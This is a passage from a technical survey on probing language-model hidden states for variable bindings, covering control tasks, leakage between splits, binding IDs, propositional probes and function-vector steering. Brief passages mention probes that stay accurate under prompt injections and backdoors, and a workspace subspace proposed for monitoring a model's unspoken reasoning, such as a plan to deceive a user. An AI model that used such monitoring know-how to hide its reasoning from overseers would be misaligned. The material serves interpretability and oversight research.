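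Even when the model answers wrongly, its logits may still indicate the right answer, so a probe that recovers that answer may not be finding anything the output scores lack. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore trained a second decoder on the logits of the candidate words and compared it with a probe on the final hidden state. On 250 held-out trials with the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, the probe's loss was lower by 0.096, but the interval ran from −0.051 to 0.238, which includes zero. They could not show that the hidden state gave a decoder anything beyond the output scores.

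The counterfactual leaves a larger gap for corrected values. Every noun in the task gets only one obligation, so the counterfactual doesn't test whether a probe can distinguish an old value from a current one. In the locker design, a probe that always returned a person's first number would switch from 52 to 68 when the question changed from Ben to Dev, but it would always be wrong. A probe that picked at random between each person's two numbers would score 0.5, four times the present-set baseline.

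Ravulapalli and Chadha probed models on a task about boxes whose contents change. The probes recovered the initial contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the contents after the changes with an accuracy of 0.00 to 0.29. When Ravulapalli and colleagues let later instructions overwrite earlier pairs in their own task, probe accuracy on examples the model got wrong fell to near the present-set baseline.

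A second counterfactual can test whether a probe has information about which assignment is current. The researcher exchanges Ben's two assignments, so that he first has 91 and then 52, and keeps the question and all the numbers the same. A probe with this information should switch from 91 to 52, while one that only finds Ben's two numbers would not be expected to switch. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses comparable pairs to test a model's answers and actions. In its file-system task, two histories give a file opposite starting values, locked and unlocked, and a later event flips the lock without stating the new value. The last stated value is then always wrong, so the model cannot find the right one by picking a value that appears in the history or the one that appears last.

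### Keeping related examples together

Asking four questions about each locker text produces four nearly identical examples. If a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can recognize the text. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured this effect with questions about scientists, where a nonlinear probe had to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.904 with a random split but 0.730 with a split that kept all the questions about a scientist on the same side. The random split had let the probe use regularities specific to each scientist.

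*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), which corrects an earlier version of the same work, reports an even larger drop. The probe predicted which of two replies people preferred. For each pair of replies, the dataset contained a difference vector with one label and the negative of that vector with the opposite label. A linear probe without an offset that classifies one of these correctly also classifies the other correctly. Accuracy was 84.5 percent when one vector could be in the training set and the other in the test set, and 56.5 percent when both had to be in the same set.

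Leakage can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each test example had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set. The probe tended to give the test example its near-copy's label, so accuracy was 0.244, compared with 0.56 after the researchers split the data properly. Locker questions carry this risk because questions about the same text have different answers. A probe that has memorized "91" from a training question about Ben will return 91 when a test question on the same text is about Dev.

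Splitting by text takes no extra effort, and sometimes it doesn't change the results. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) repeated its evaluation with all variants of a problem on the same side of the split, and the results for five models changed by at most 0.003. But readers often can't tell which kind of split a study used. In a review of 78 studies of dialogue models, which face the same problem, *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) found 4 that definitely had related examples on both sides of the split and 22 that did not clearly state how they divided the data.

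### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. In their main example, the real task is to predict a word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned a random tag to each distinct word and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, they found:

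| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The real-task accuracies are nearly the same, but the large nonlinear probe could memorize arbitrary tags almost as well as it predicted real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

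Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6 percent) but more selective (31.4) on ELMo's second layer than on its first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe used it as a cue.

Control tasks are harder to apply to values that a text assigns. For lockers, the obvious control task gives each name a fixed random number, so the right answer for Ben is always 25 whatever the text says. Because the question contains the name and there are only four names, a linear probe should learn this task perfectly. If it scores 70 percent on the real task, its selectivity is then −30, even if it has recovered genuine bindings. *Probing Classifiers* notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to, for instance, properties of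 sentences. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) leaves them out of a study of letter counting, arguing that a probe can't benefit from memorized words if no word appears in both the training and test sets. For lockers, too, it is better to rule out memorization in the design, by drawing new numbers for every text or testing on new names.

Selectivity tests for memorization, so high selectivity does not show that a probe has found the right feature. Barez and colleagues write that it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. But if the last correction always concerns the person in the question, a probe that merely returns the last number mentioned will also have very high selectivity, because that cue really is in the hidden state.

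Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, dispute the premise that control accuracy depends only on the probe. They gave words random tags and trained probes to predict the tags from GPT-2's hidden states, then repeated this on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If only the probe mattered, the scores should have been similar, but control accuracy fell from 48.8 to 35.8 percent for a linear probe and from 69.6 to 45.7 percent for a nonlinear one. Trained hidden states apparently make it easier for a probe to recognize a word, and therefore to memorize its tag.

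This can make a good method look bad. Li and colleagues trained a short prefix of artificial tokens that leads GPT-2 itself to output the tag, without a separate classifier. By the control task, this was the least selective of their three methods, with a difference of 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But the prefix also learned the least on its own, as measured on the random copy. There it reached only 13.1 percent on real parts of speech, barely more than the 12.6 percent from always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8 percent.

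Selectivity is still useful, even though the objection is right about what the control score measures. In explaining the difference between ELMo's layers, Hewitt and Liang already assume that some representations make words easier to recognize. A small difference between real and control accuracy still means that memorization could account for most of the score, but it doesn't show whether the probe or the representation made memorization easy.

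### Controls for position

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to a different shortcut. They inserted individual hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into runs in which the model had to answer immediately. They trained linear probes to predict from a hidden state whether inserting it would lead to the right answer. Earlier states led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating how far into the reasoning a state came from.

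The first control gave all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe could predict the label only by recovering the position. The second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed any link between label and content. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probes had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second. Position was recoverable, but it explained little of the real score. All states from one question were kept in the same fold, so the control probes, like the real ones, could not benefit from questions seen in training.

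In the locker task, the equivalent of the second control shuffles the answers among texts where the correct number is in the same position, such as sixth. This preserves the distribution of numbers at each position, so a probe that uses only this distribution stays just as accurate.

If the label changes step by step along a sequence, shuffling single labels would destroy that pattern as well as the link between labels and hidden states. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swapped whole label histories between sequences. When the label was the order of three repeatedly reshuffled objects, the control probes stayed close to 0.177, the score a probe can get from position alone. The real probe on a transformer reached 0.938.

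### Shuffled labels, untrained models and random subspaces

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels across the whole dataset and retrain the probe. It should then score at chance on new texts, and if it doesn't, the data or the code probably has a leak. Scoring at chance rules out little else. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to any shortcut as well as to the information being probed for, so a probe that detects only the last number mentioned would also pass.

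Shuffling labels is more useful when the chance level of a measurement is unknown. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked whether models have a common internal signal for abandoning a right answer and for correcting a wrong one after a user objects. Lee computed a direction for each as the difference between two average hidden states. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.785, where 1 means they point the same way, but shuffling the labels still gave 0.6 to 0.9. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, but the components of hidden states are strongly correlated, so differences between averages can line up whatever the labels are. Lee withdrew the measurement and trained a probe on one kind of case and tested it on the other, a test whose chance level is 0.5 regardless of the geometry.

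Comparing a model with an untrained copy shows how much a probe can recover from the architecture and the input alone. Li and colleagues' linear probe scored 38.8 percent on a random GPT-2 that had learned nothing about language, three times the score for always choosing the most common tag. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) attributes a comparable result to similarities between token embeddings, which random projections preserve. In the locker task, an untrained model's attention would mix all the earlier tokens into the query position, and a probe might detect from the mixture which numbers occurred. If a probe on the trained model does no better, its score is not evidence that the model learned to track lockers during training.

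One untrained copy may not be enough as a control. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, found that two random initializations of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. A trained model that beats a single untrained copy by 0.03 may do so only because that copy had a poor random initialization.

Some claims are about the directions a probe finds rather than its accuracy. A probe for 20 locker numbers has a weight matrix with 20 rows. Only differences between scores affect the prediction, so the researcher can subtract the rows' average, which leaves them spanning at most 19 directions. A random subspace of the same rank provides a baseline. In a hidden state with 4,096 components, 19 random directions capture on average 19/4,096, or about 0.5 percent, of the squared length of any fixed set of vectors.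 *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to the gradients of a model's prediction loss. If the probe's directions captured 2 percent of the gradients' squared length, that would be about four times the baseline.

Judging by Lee's cosines, though, directions fitted to real hidden states can be more alike than random ones even when the labels are meaningless. Wang and colleagues allow for this by computing the same ratio for a probe trained on a control task and subtracting it on a logarithmic scale. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses random directions differently, training probes on 64 random combinations of a hidden state's components to see how much information survives the compression. It also uses shuffled labels and a classifier given only the text, and it tests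 the probe on types of scenario that were not in its training data.

A probe for the current value would need to pass most of the following tests:

| Shortcut or error | Control | What passing rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Which values are present | Present-set baseline; classifier trained on the text alone | The probe merely guesses among the values in the text |
| Last value mentioned | Query-entity counterfactual; separate score for the last person corrected | The probe gives one answer whatever the question |
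| The person's values, without their order | Exchange the old and current assignments | The probe finds the person's values but not which is current |
| Mention counts | Mention old and current values equally often | The probe picks the value with the more telling count |
| Position in the text | Vary the order; shuffle labels within each position | The score comes from where answers usually occur |
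| Label frequency | Use all values equally often; compare with always giving the most common answer | The probe favors common answers |
| Memorized item identity | New assignments in every text; new names in the test set; control task where it fits | The probe has learned a fixed answer for each name |
| The model's upcoming answer | Decoder trained on the candidate logits | The probe recovers only what the output scores already contain |
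| Best layer chosen on the test set | Separate data for choosing the layer | The score is the luckiest of many |
| Near-copies in training and test data | Keep all questions about a text on the same side | The probe recognizes texts |
| Information that any such network passes along | Several untrained copies of the model | The score needs nothing that the model learned |
| Directions that agree whatever the labels | Shuffled labels; random subspaces of equal rank | The agreement comes from the geometry of the hidden states |

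## How models represent which item goes with which value

These controls test whether a probe has recovered a binding, but not how the model represents that binding. The representation determines where in the model a probe must be applied and whether a linear probe can recover the binding.

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a model binds an item to a value by giving both a matching tag, which they call a *binding ID*. Each hidden state is then a sum:

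Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here e is the item, a is the value and k is the number of the pair. In the original locker assignments, the hidden state at "Ben" would be a vector for the name plus a tag for pair 2, and the hidden state at "52" would be a vector for 52 plus a tag for pair 2. The two tags can differ, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Ben, the model finds the number whose tag matches Ben's, so the hidden state at "52" needs no information about Ben.

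Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, using texts that place two people in the capitals of two countries. They first tested for *factorizability*, meaning that each hidden state contains its own content and tag and nothing else that affects the answer. They replaced the hidden states at the first country with those from the same position in another text. If that text had Peru there, the model should answer that Alice lives in Lima, and its answer about Bob should stay the same. The results matched this prediction. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about the new name and gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates when asked about the old one.

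The second test was for *position independence*. LLaMA encodes position inside attention, so researchers can make a hidden state appear to come from elsewhere in the text without changing its content. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped. The model's answers hardly changed, though they should have reversed if it matched names to countries by position. Moving the countries had a small effect, making a country more probable when it appeared later, regardless of whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treated this as a general bias and corrected for it when measuring accuracy.

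The most direct test is to swap the tags. Researchers cannot observe a tag separately from the word it is attached to, but they can easily estimate the difference between two tags. Subtracting the first name's hidden state from the second's and averaging over 500 texts gives approximately b_E(2) − b_E(1), because the effects of the names themselves average out. Adding this difference to the first name's hidden state and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags.

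| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping the tags of only the people or only the cities makes the model give the other person's city almost every time. Swapping both restores the right answers, so the model's answer depends on whether the person's and city's tags match, not on which tag the person has.

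The tags also seem to be largely independent of the subject matter. In texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and put in tag differences estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.80 with differences from texts about favorite foods and 0.71 with differences from texts about colored shapes, compared with 0.88 with differences from the same task and 0.31 with random vectors. Mixtures of tags also worked as tags if they were far enough apart. When two pairs had nearly the same tag, the model chose between them no better than chance.

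Multiple-choice questions were an exception. In one task, Tulu-13B read a list that assigned one letter to "Negative" and another to "Positive." The researchers replaced the hidden states at the end of each word with those from a list in which the letters were swapped. This almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter, even though the words were the same in both lists and should have had the same tags under the tag account. In this task, the hidden state at each word apparently contained the letter itself.

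### What a probe can read at one token

If the tag account holds for lockers, a linear probe on the hidden state at "52" can recover the number and its tag. The tag shows that 52 belongs to the second pair, but not that the second pair is Ben's. Linking 52 to Ben also requires comparing its tag with the one in the hidden state at "Ben."

Giving a linear probe both vectors does not solve the problem. Suppose there are only two pairs, and let *s* be +1 if the name has the first tag and −1 if it has the second. Let *t* be the same for the number. The two belong together when *st* is +1, which is the XOR pattern again. The simplest readout that can form the product is bilinear:

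score = h(name)ᵀ H h(number)

The matrix H specifies which directions at the name go with which directions at the number.

A linear probe can still succeed on a single token if the model has already done the comparison. The model may have done so by the query position, where Ravulapalli and colleagues placed their probes for the entity-obligation task. A probe at "52" might also recover "Ben" if attention has carried the name forward, even though the model matches the pair by its tags.

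The tags appear to consist largely of order information. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) studied texts about boxes and their contents and found a low-rank subspace that encodes each pair's place in the sequence, called its ordering ID. Shifting hidden states along the main direction of this subspace made the model output a different box's contents. This is compatible with the position test, because changing a token's apparent location doesn't erase order information already stored in its hidden state.

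*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) examines texts that give several facts about each person, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm." The researchers fitted a linear regression to predict two numbers from the hidden state at each city: the person's place in the order of people and the relation's place in the order of relations. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, a few directions at a middle layer were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The cities' hidden states, projected onto the top two directions, formed a grid with people along one axis and relations along the other. Perturbing the hidden states within this subspace sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while equivalent changes in a random subspace had little or no effect.

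A linear probe at "Perm" could therefore recover "first person, second relation." This is more than a single tag provides, but it does not include the name Sean. A fact's place in the order correlates closely with its location in the text, so Dai and colleagues varied the templates and paraphrased the texts to make location a less reliable cue.

### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a probe that does compare tokens. It takes the hidden states for a passage and returns a list of statements such as "Alice lives in Laos." They used Tulu-2-13B and passages that describe two people, giving each person's country, occupation and favorite food.

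The first stage uses four linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each reads every token and returns a value or "none." The direction for a value is the average hidden state for that value minus the average over all values of that kind. The second stage assigns every country, occupation and food it has found to the name with the highest binding similarity:

d(s, t) = h(s)ᵀ U S² Uᵀ h(t)

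The columns of U span the *binding subspace*, and S weights them. Projecting onto this subspace is meant to remove the words' content and leave the tags.

The researchers could have estimated the subspace from labeled pairs, but it would then have covered only the variation in their training texts. They used the model's own sensitivity instead. They took a text about two people and moved the tags to their midpoints, so that the model could no longer tell the pairs apart and gave the right country a probability of about 0.5. They then considered adding a small vector x to one name and y to its country, and subtracting the same vectors from the other pair. If x and y work as matching tags, the probability of the right answer, F(x, y), rises above 0.5. The matrix of mixed second derivatives,

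H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF

measures how strongly each direction at a name interacts with each direction at a country. It isolates the product term that a linear probe lacks. The leading singular vectors of H give the subspace. Feng and colleagues computed it from texts about two people, but exchanging hidden-state components within it also swapped bindings in texts about three.

The probes were trained only on simple English templates, then tested on versions that GPT-3.5-turbo had rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. Their output was scored with the Jaccard index, the number of statements in both the decoded and the true list divided by the number in at least one of them. If a passage contains six true statements and the probe returns five of them plus one false one, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. On both the stories and the Spanish texts, the probes came within 10 percent of the score from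 prompting the model for the information.

The decoded statements were also more faithful to the passage than the model's answers in three settings that distort those answers: prompt injections (instructions planted in the input), backdoors (triggers that training has linked to bad behavior) and gender bias. In these cases the model still represented who has which occupation, in a form that could be matched to names, even though its answer did not reflect it. Since the probes read the tokens of the passage itself, this supports the weakest sense of storage, that the statements remain available for lookup, but it is not evidence that the model keeps a running summary.

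No one in these passages changes country or occupation, and Feng and colleagues leave state changes to future work. In the text with corrections, the first stage would find both 52 and 91. If both tied as the best match for Ben, the second stage would return both statements, since it has no step for deciding which is current. This leaves open whether a correction changes any tags.

### What happens in longer lists

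Much of the evidence for matching by order comes from lists of two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 and found that order alone doesn't explain how models retrieve the answer. They distinguish three mechanisms. The *positional* mechanism retrieves the answer from the group at a particular position in the list, such as the second. The *lexical* mechanism retrieves it from the group that contains the item in the question. The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer directly to the answer's own token.

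To separate them, the researchers copied the last token's hidden state from one run to another. In their main example, the first text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. They took the hidden state from the second run, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the first. The model's new answer then reveals what the state contained:

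| Information in the copied hidden state | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| "The second group" | Jam |
| "The group with Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tea |

With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined Gemma-2-2B's answers when it indicated the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20 percent of them when it indicated a group in the middle of the list. Many of the remaining answers fit none of the three mechanisms exactly but came from groups close to the indicated position. The order signal was still present but too diffuse to pick out one group, as one would expect from Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses pairs whose tags are too similar.

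The other two mechanisms compensate, and which one dominates depends on the answer's position in its group. In "Tim loves tea," the hidden state at "Tim" cannot contain information about tea, which comes later. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea," and it relies on the reflexive pointer instead. When the answer comes last in its group, the model relies mostly on the lexical mechanism.

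A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the word "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer was an item missing from the first, such as cod. Copying the hidden state at the same layer no longer made the model give the second text's answer, but copying it one layer later did. The earlier state must have contained a pointer to an item that wasn't in the first text. A probe that recovers the right value at such a layer may be reading the pointer before the model has retrieved the value.

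They combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

The indices p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate, and a bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider for groups in the middle, and the weights on the other two terms also vary with position. On a scale where 1 means identical probability distributions, the formula's predictions averaged 0.95 in similarity to the model's. A version that used only position, and treated it as pointing to exactly one group, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested two of these models on all ten tasks and the rest on two tasks.

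A probe trained on short lists can therefore give a misleading picture of long ones. With three pairs, the order signal is sharp, and a probe that learns directions for "first," "second" and "third" may look like a general detector of bindings. In the middle of a 20-item list, the same kind of probe would tend to return a neighboring item's value, even where the model used the lexical or reflexive signal to answer correctly. This error would not show that the model had lost the binding. To check whether it had, researchers can train on lists as long as those in the test and report accuracy separately for each position, because an average hides the problem. For example, a probe that is always right for the first two and last two of 20 items, but right 20 percent of the time for the other 16, has an overall accuracy of 36 percent.

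When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences among the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. A long conversation with occasional corrections is more like this setting than like four short sentences about lockers.

### Role information inside and outside the verbalizable subspace

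Probe results also depend on which part of the hidden state the probe reads. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) examined a subspace that Gurnee and colleagues had proposed as a readable workspace for a model's unspoken thoughts. Each word in the vocabulary has a direction in the residual stream that, on average, raises that word's logit. The workspace part of a hidden state is the part that a small number of these directions can reconstruct, and a monitor can list the corresponding words. But the words "model," "user," "plan" and "deceive" could describe either a model planning to deceive a user or a user planning to deceive a model.

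The study tested whether this subspace encodes such roles. Its 2,400 sentences varied role and word order independently, as in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer was treated by the doctor," so a probe could not infer the role from position alone. These are the accuracies at the last token of the sentence, where guessing would score 0.50:

| Model | Workspace part | Random subspace of the same rank | Everything except the workspace part | Whole residual stream |
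|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.573 | 0.589 | 0.949 | 0.975 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

The workspace part contained no more readable role information than the random subspace did, and nonlinear probes did not change this.

The near-perfect scores come from probes trained and tested on the same pair of people, such as doctor and nurse. When Dawlah and colleagues tested on a pair the probe had not seen, accuracy on the full residual stream at the last token was 0.283, so the probe mostly gave the opposite role. At the person's own token, accuracy was 0.594 to 0.644 on the full stream and 0.510 to 0.524 on the workspace part. Probes can clearly read the roles of people they were trained on, but the evidence for one role direction that works for everyone is modest.

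The researchers then tried to change roles by pushing hidden states along a direction fitted to the model's answers. In Gemma-3-12B, the push moved the log-odds of naming a given person as the agent by +0.94 in one direction and −0.99 in the other, while a random push moved them by −0.01. A change in binding should also affect the gap between sentences in which that person is the agent and sentences in which the other person is. But that gap changed no more than it did with a direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. The push seems to have biased the answer without changing the role the model had assigned.

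This negative result is weak because a check on the strength of the edits failed. Swapping one person for another within the workspace changed the relevant probability by at most 0.0048 in any model, far short of the 0.05 the researchers required in advance.

By contrast, removing the ten most active workspace directions at the person's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 0.990 to 0.740, while accuracy on a comparison task that did not involve roles stayed at 0.920. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect on role accuracy. In Qwen3.6-27B, role accuracy fell only from 0.790 to 0.768. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 0.883 to 0.736, but comparison accuracy fell too, so the damage may not have been specific to binding.

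In one of the three models, binding depended on a subspace in which probes had found almost no role information. This may be partly because the two tests treated the subspace differently. The probe received a sum of up to 16 directions with no negative weights, whereas the removal test deleted everything in the span of ten directions, including components absent from the probe's input.

### Readable properties and unreadable labels

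*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a related contrast between simple properties and bindings. Each prompt gives the rules of a small graph in which two actions, A and B, lead through arbitrarily labelled states to different rewards. Gemma-4-31B has to answer with the letter of the better action. At the last token before the answer, linear probes decoded the action the model was about to choose with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the layer, and the gap between the rewards with about 0.93.

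Labels were much harder to recover. Sion's original probe used a bilinear score to compare the hidden state before the answer with a vector for each candidate label. It performed near chance even at identifying the first state after the chosen action, which the prompt stated explicitly. Each label's vector was the average of its input embeddings, which contain no information about the prompt. When Sion instead used the hidden states from where the labels appeared in the prompt, accuracy rose to about 0.96. The tag account would predict this difference, because a label taken out of context has no tag to match.

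The improvement does not show that the binding was present at the query position. A control decoder that received the chosen letter and the labels' hidden states, but not the hidden state before the answer, reached up to 1.00. The labels' hidden states must therefore already have indicated which branch each label belonged to. The model also had little need for a label at the query position, since its answer was only a letter.

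The probe's results for the unchosen branch had another flaw. The second step of the graph had two labels, one on each branch, so a decoder could identify the chosen one and return the other. This strategy was right on both members of a pair of related graphs 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.8 percent for the probe that looked for the unchosen label directly. Sion then built pairs of graphs in which the answer switched while the chosen branch and the hidden states at the two candidate labels stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 52.1 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The probing method was working, because it picked out a label on the chosen branch from 12 candidates with 88.6 percent accuracy.

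Any binding test with two items and two values allows the same shortcut. If a text mentions only Ana and Ben and lockers 14 and 52, a probe that identifies Ana's number can return Ben's by elimination, without any information about Ben. With four people, it would first have to identify the other three numbers.

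## Whether a probe can read the rule in force

When a text lists its bindings, it contains the answer to any question about them, but a rule also covers inputs the text never mentions. Given "France: Paris, Kenya: Nairobi, Peru:", a model can answer "Lima" because it has inferred from two examples that it should give the capital, though neither "capital" nor "Lima" appears in the prompt. A researcher can therefore probe for the rule ("capital") or for its output on the current input ("Lima"), and a probe may find one without the other.

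### Task vectors and function vectors

In 2023, two groups found that a single vector can carry such a rule from one prompt to another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson called theirs a *task vector*, and Todd and colleagues called theirs a *function vector*. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that a task vector comes directly from the residual stream, while a function vector comes from a few attention heads that matter for the task.

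To get a task vector, a researcher runs the model on a prompt with examples and saves the last token's hidden state at a middle layer. A function vector takes more steps, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes for a parts-of-speech task. The normal prompt is "tree:noun, run:verb, quickly:adverb, ire:", and a corrupted version shuffles the labels so the examples no longer follow the rule. The researchers save each attention head's output at "ire" in the normal run and insert it into the corrupted run, one head at a time. The heads that do most to restore the right answer must carry information about the rule. Averaging their outputs over many prompts gives the function vector.

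To make the model apply the rule without examples, the researcher gives it a new input and adds the vector to its hidden state at one layer. With a vector for capitals, the model should answer "Lima" for Peru and "Nairobi" for Kenya. A vector that works for both can't simply contain the answer.

### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf expected such vectors to fail wherever the right answer could not be read from the model's hidden states. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. The study covered 12 tasks, including capitals, antonyms, past tenses, first letters and the typical colors of objects. It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with eight wordings of each task. For each wording and layer, Nadaf computed

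v = E[h | with examples] − E[h | without examples]

from the last token of 15 prompts with five examples each and of the same 15 prompts without examples. Nadaf then added αv to the last token's hidden state in new prompts without examples, trying different layers and values of α between 0.5 and 5.

The main decoder was the *logit lens*, which needs no training of its own. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to an intermediate hidden state. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if, at the best layer, its first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10 percent of inputs. Steering counted as successful if more than 10 percent of the steered answers were right. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both tests, one failed both, and three passed only the readability test. In the other ten, steering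 succeeded although the answer was not readable at any layer.

Two stronger decoders followed. The first rescaled and shifted each component of the hidden state before applying the lens, in case middle layers use a slightly different format from the last one. It brought only one case over the threshold. The second was a nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units, which Nadaf tested on inputs it had not seen in training. It recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. These four examples include two that it recovered and two that it did not:

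| Task and model | Steered accuracy, best wording | Logit lens, top 10 | Nonlinear probe, top 10 | Control probe, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama base | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
| First letters, Gemma instruct | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Object colors, Llama base | 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms, Mistral instruct | 0.44 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 |

For object colors, the probe included the right color in its top ten for 82.4 percent of the test prompts, but an identical probe trained after Nadaf had shuffled the colors among the objects reached 88.2 percent. The probe's selectivity was therefore negative, and Nadaf rejected the result. The task has only about eight colors, so a probe can ignore the object, list the common colors and nearly always include the right one. The same thing happened in all six models.

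Rejecting the score was right, but the rejection doesn't show that the hidden states lack the color. With ten guesses and about eight colors, even a probe that recovered every object's color could hardly have beaten the control. Scoring only the first guess would have been a better test.

The nonlinear probe also failed to recover some answers that the simpler lens recovered. For plurals in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the lens scored 0.900 and the probe scored 0.000. Nearly every noun has its own plural, so the correct plurals of the test nouns had probably never appeared in the probe's training data. The synonym result may have the same explanation.

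The gap for capitals may partly come from how Nadaf scored the answers. The lens results in the table are from runs without the vector, in which the base Llama model named the capital only 8 percent of the time. Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the vector, and the lens score still never exceeded 0.078. This is odd, because the lens gives the model's own output at the last layer, so if the model were about to name the capital, it would have to appear there. However, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens score covered only the first. Many steered answers may have begun with another token, such as a quotation mark.

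In Mistral, by contrast, the vector often made the answer readable. For object colors in the instruction-tuned version, the lens score rose from 0.012 to 0.918.

Nadaf also applied the lens to the vectors themselves. Even vectors that steered with over 90 percent accuracy produced mostly unrelated tokens, such as "deo" and "aber." Nadaf concludes that they contain instructions for a computation rather than answers. But according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the top tokens for a task vector often belong to the task's set of possible answers, especially in GPT-J. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) applied a different lens to individual attention heads. For Gemma-2's best head for capitals, a capital that did not appear in the task typically ranked 89th out of about 256,000 tokens. The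 same lens revealed little for antonyms in GPT-2. Whether a vector counts as undecodable therefore depends on the decoder and the model.

Nadaf's decoders all tested for the answer, such as "Lima," rather than the rule, such as "capital," so their failures don't show that the rule is unreadable. The vector v is the difference between the average hidden states with and without examples, so the two kinds of prompt must differ along v on average. A researcher would have to train a probe on prompts with different rules to find out whether it can distinguish one rule from another.

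### The content may come before the label

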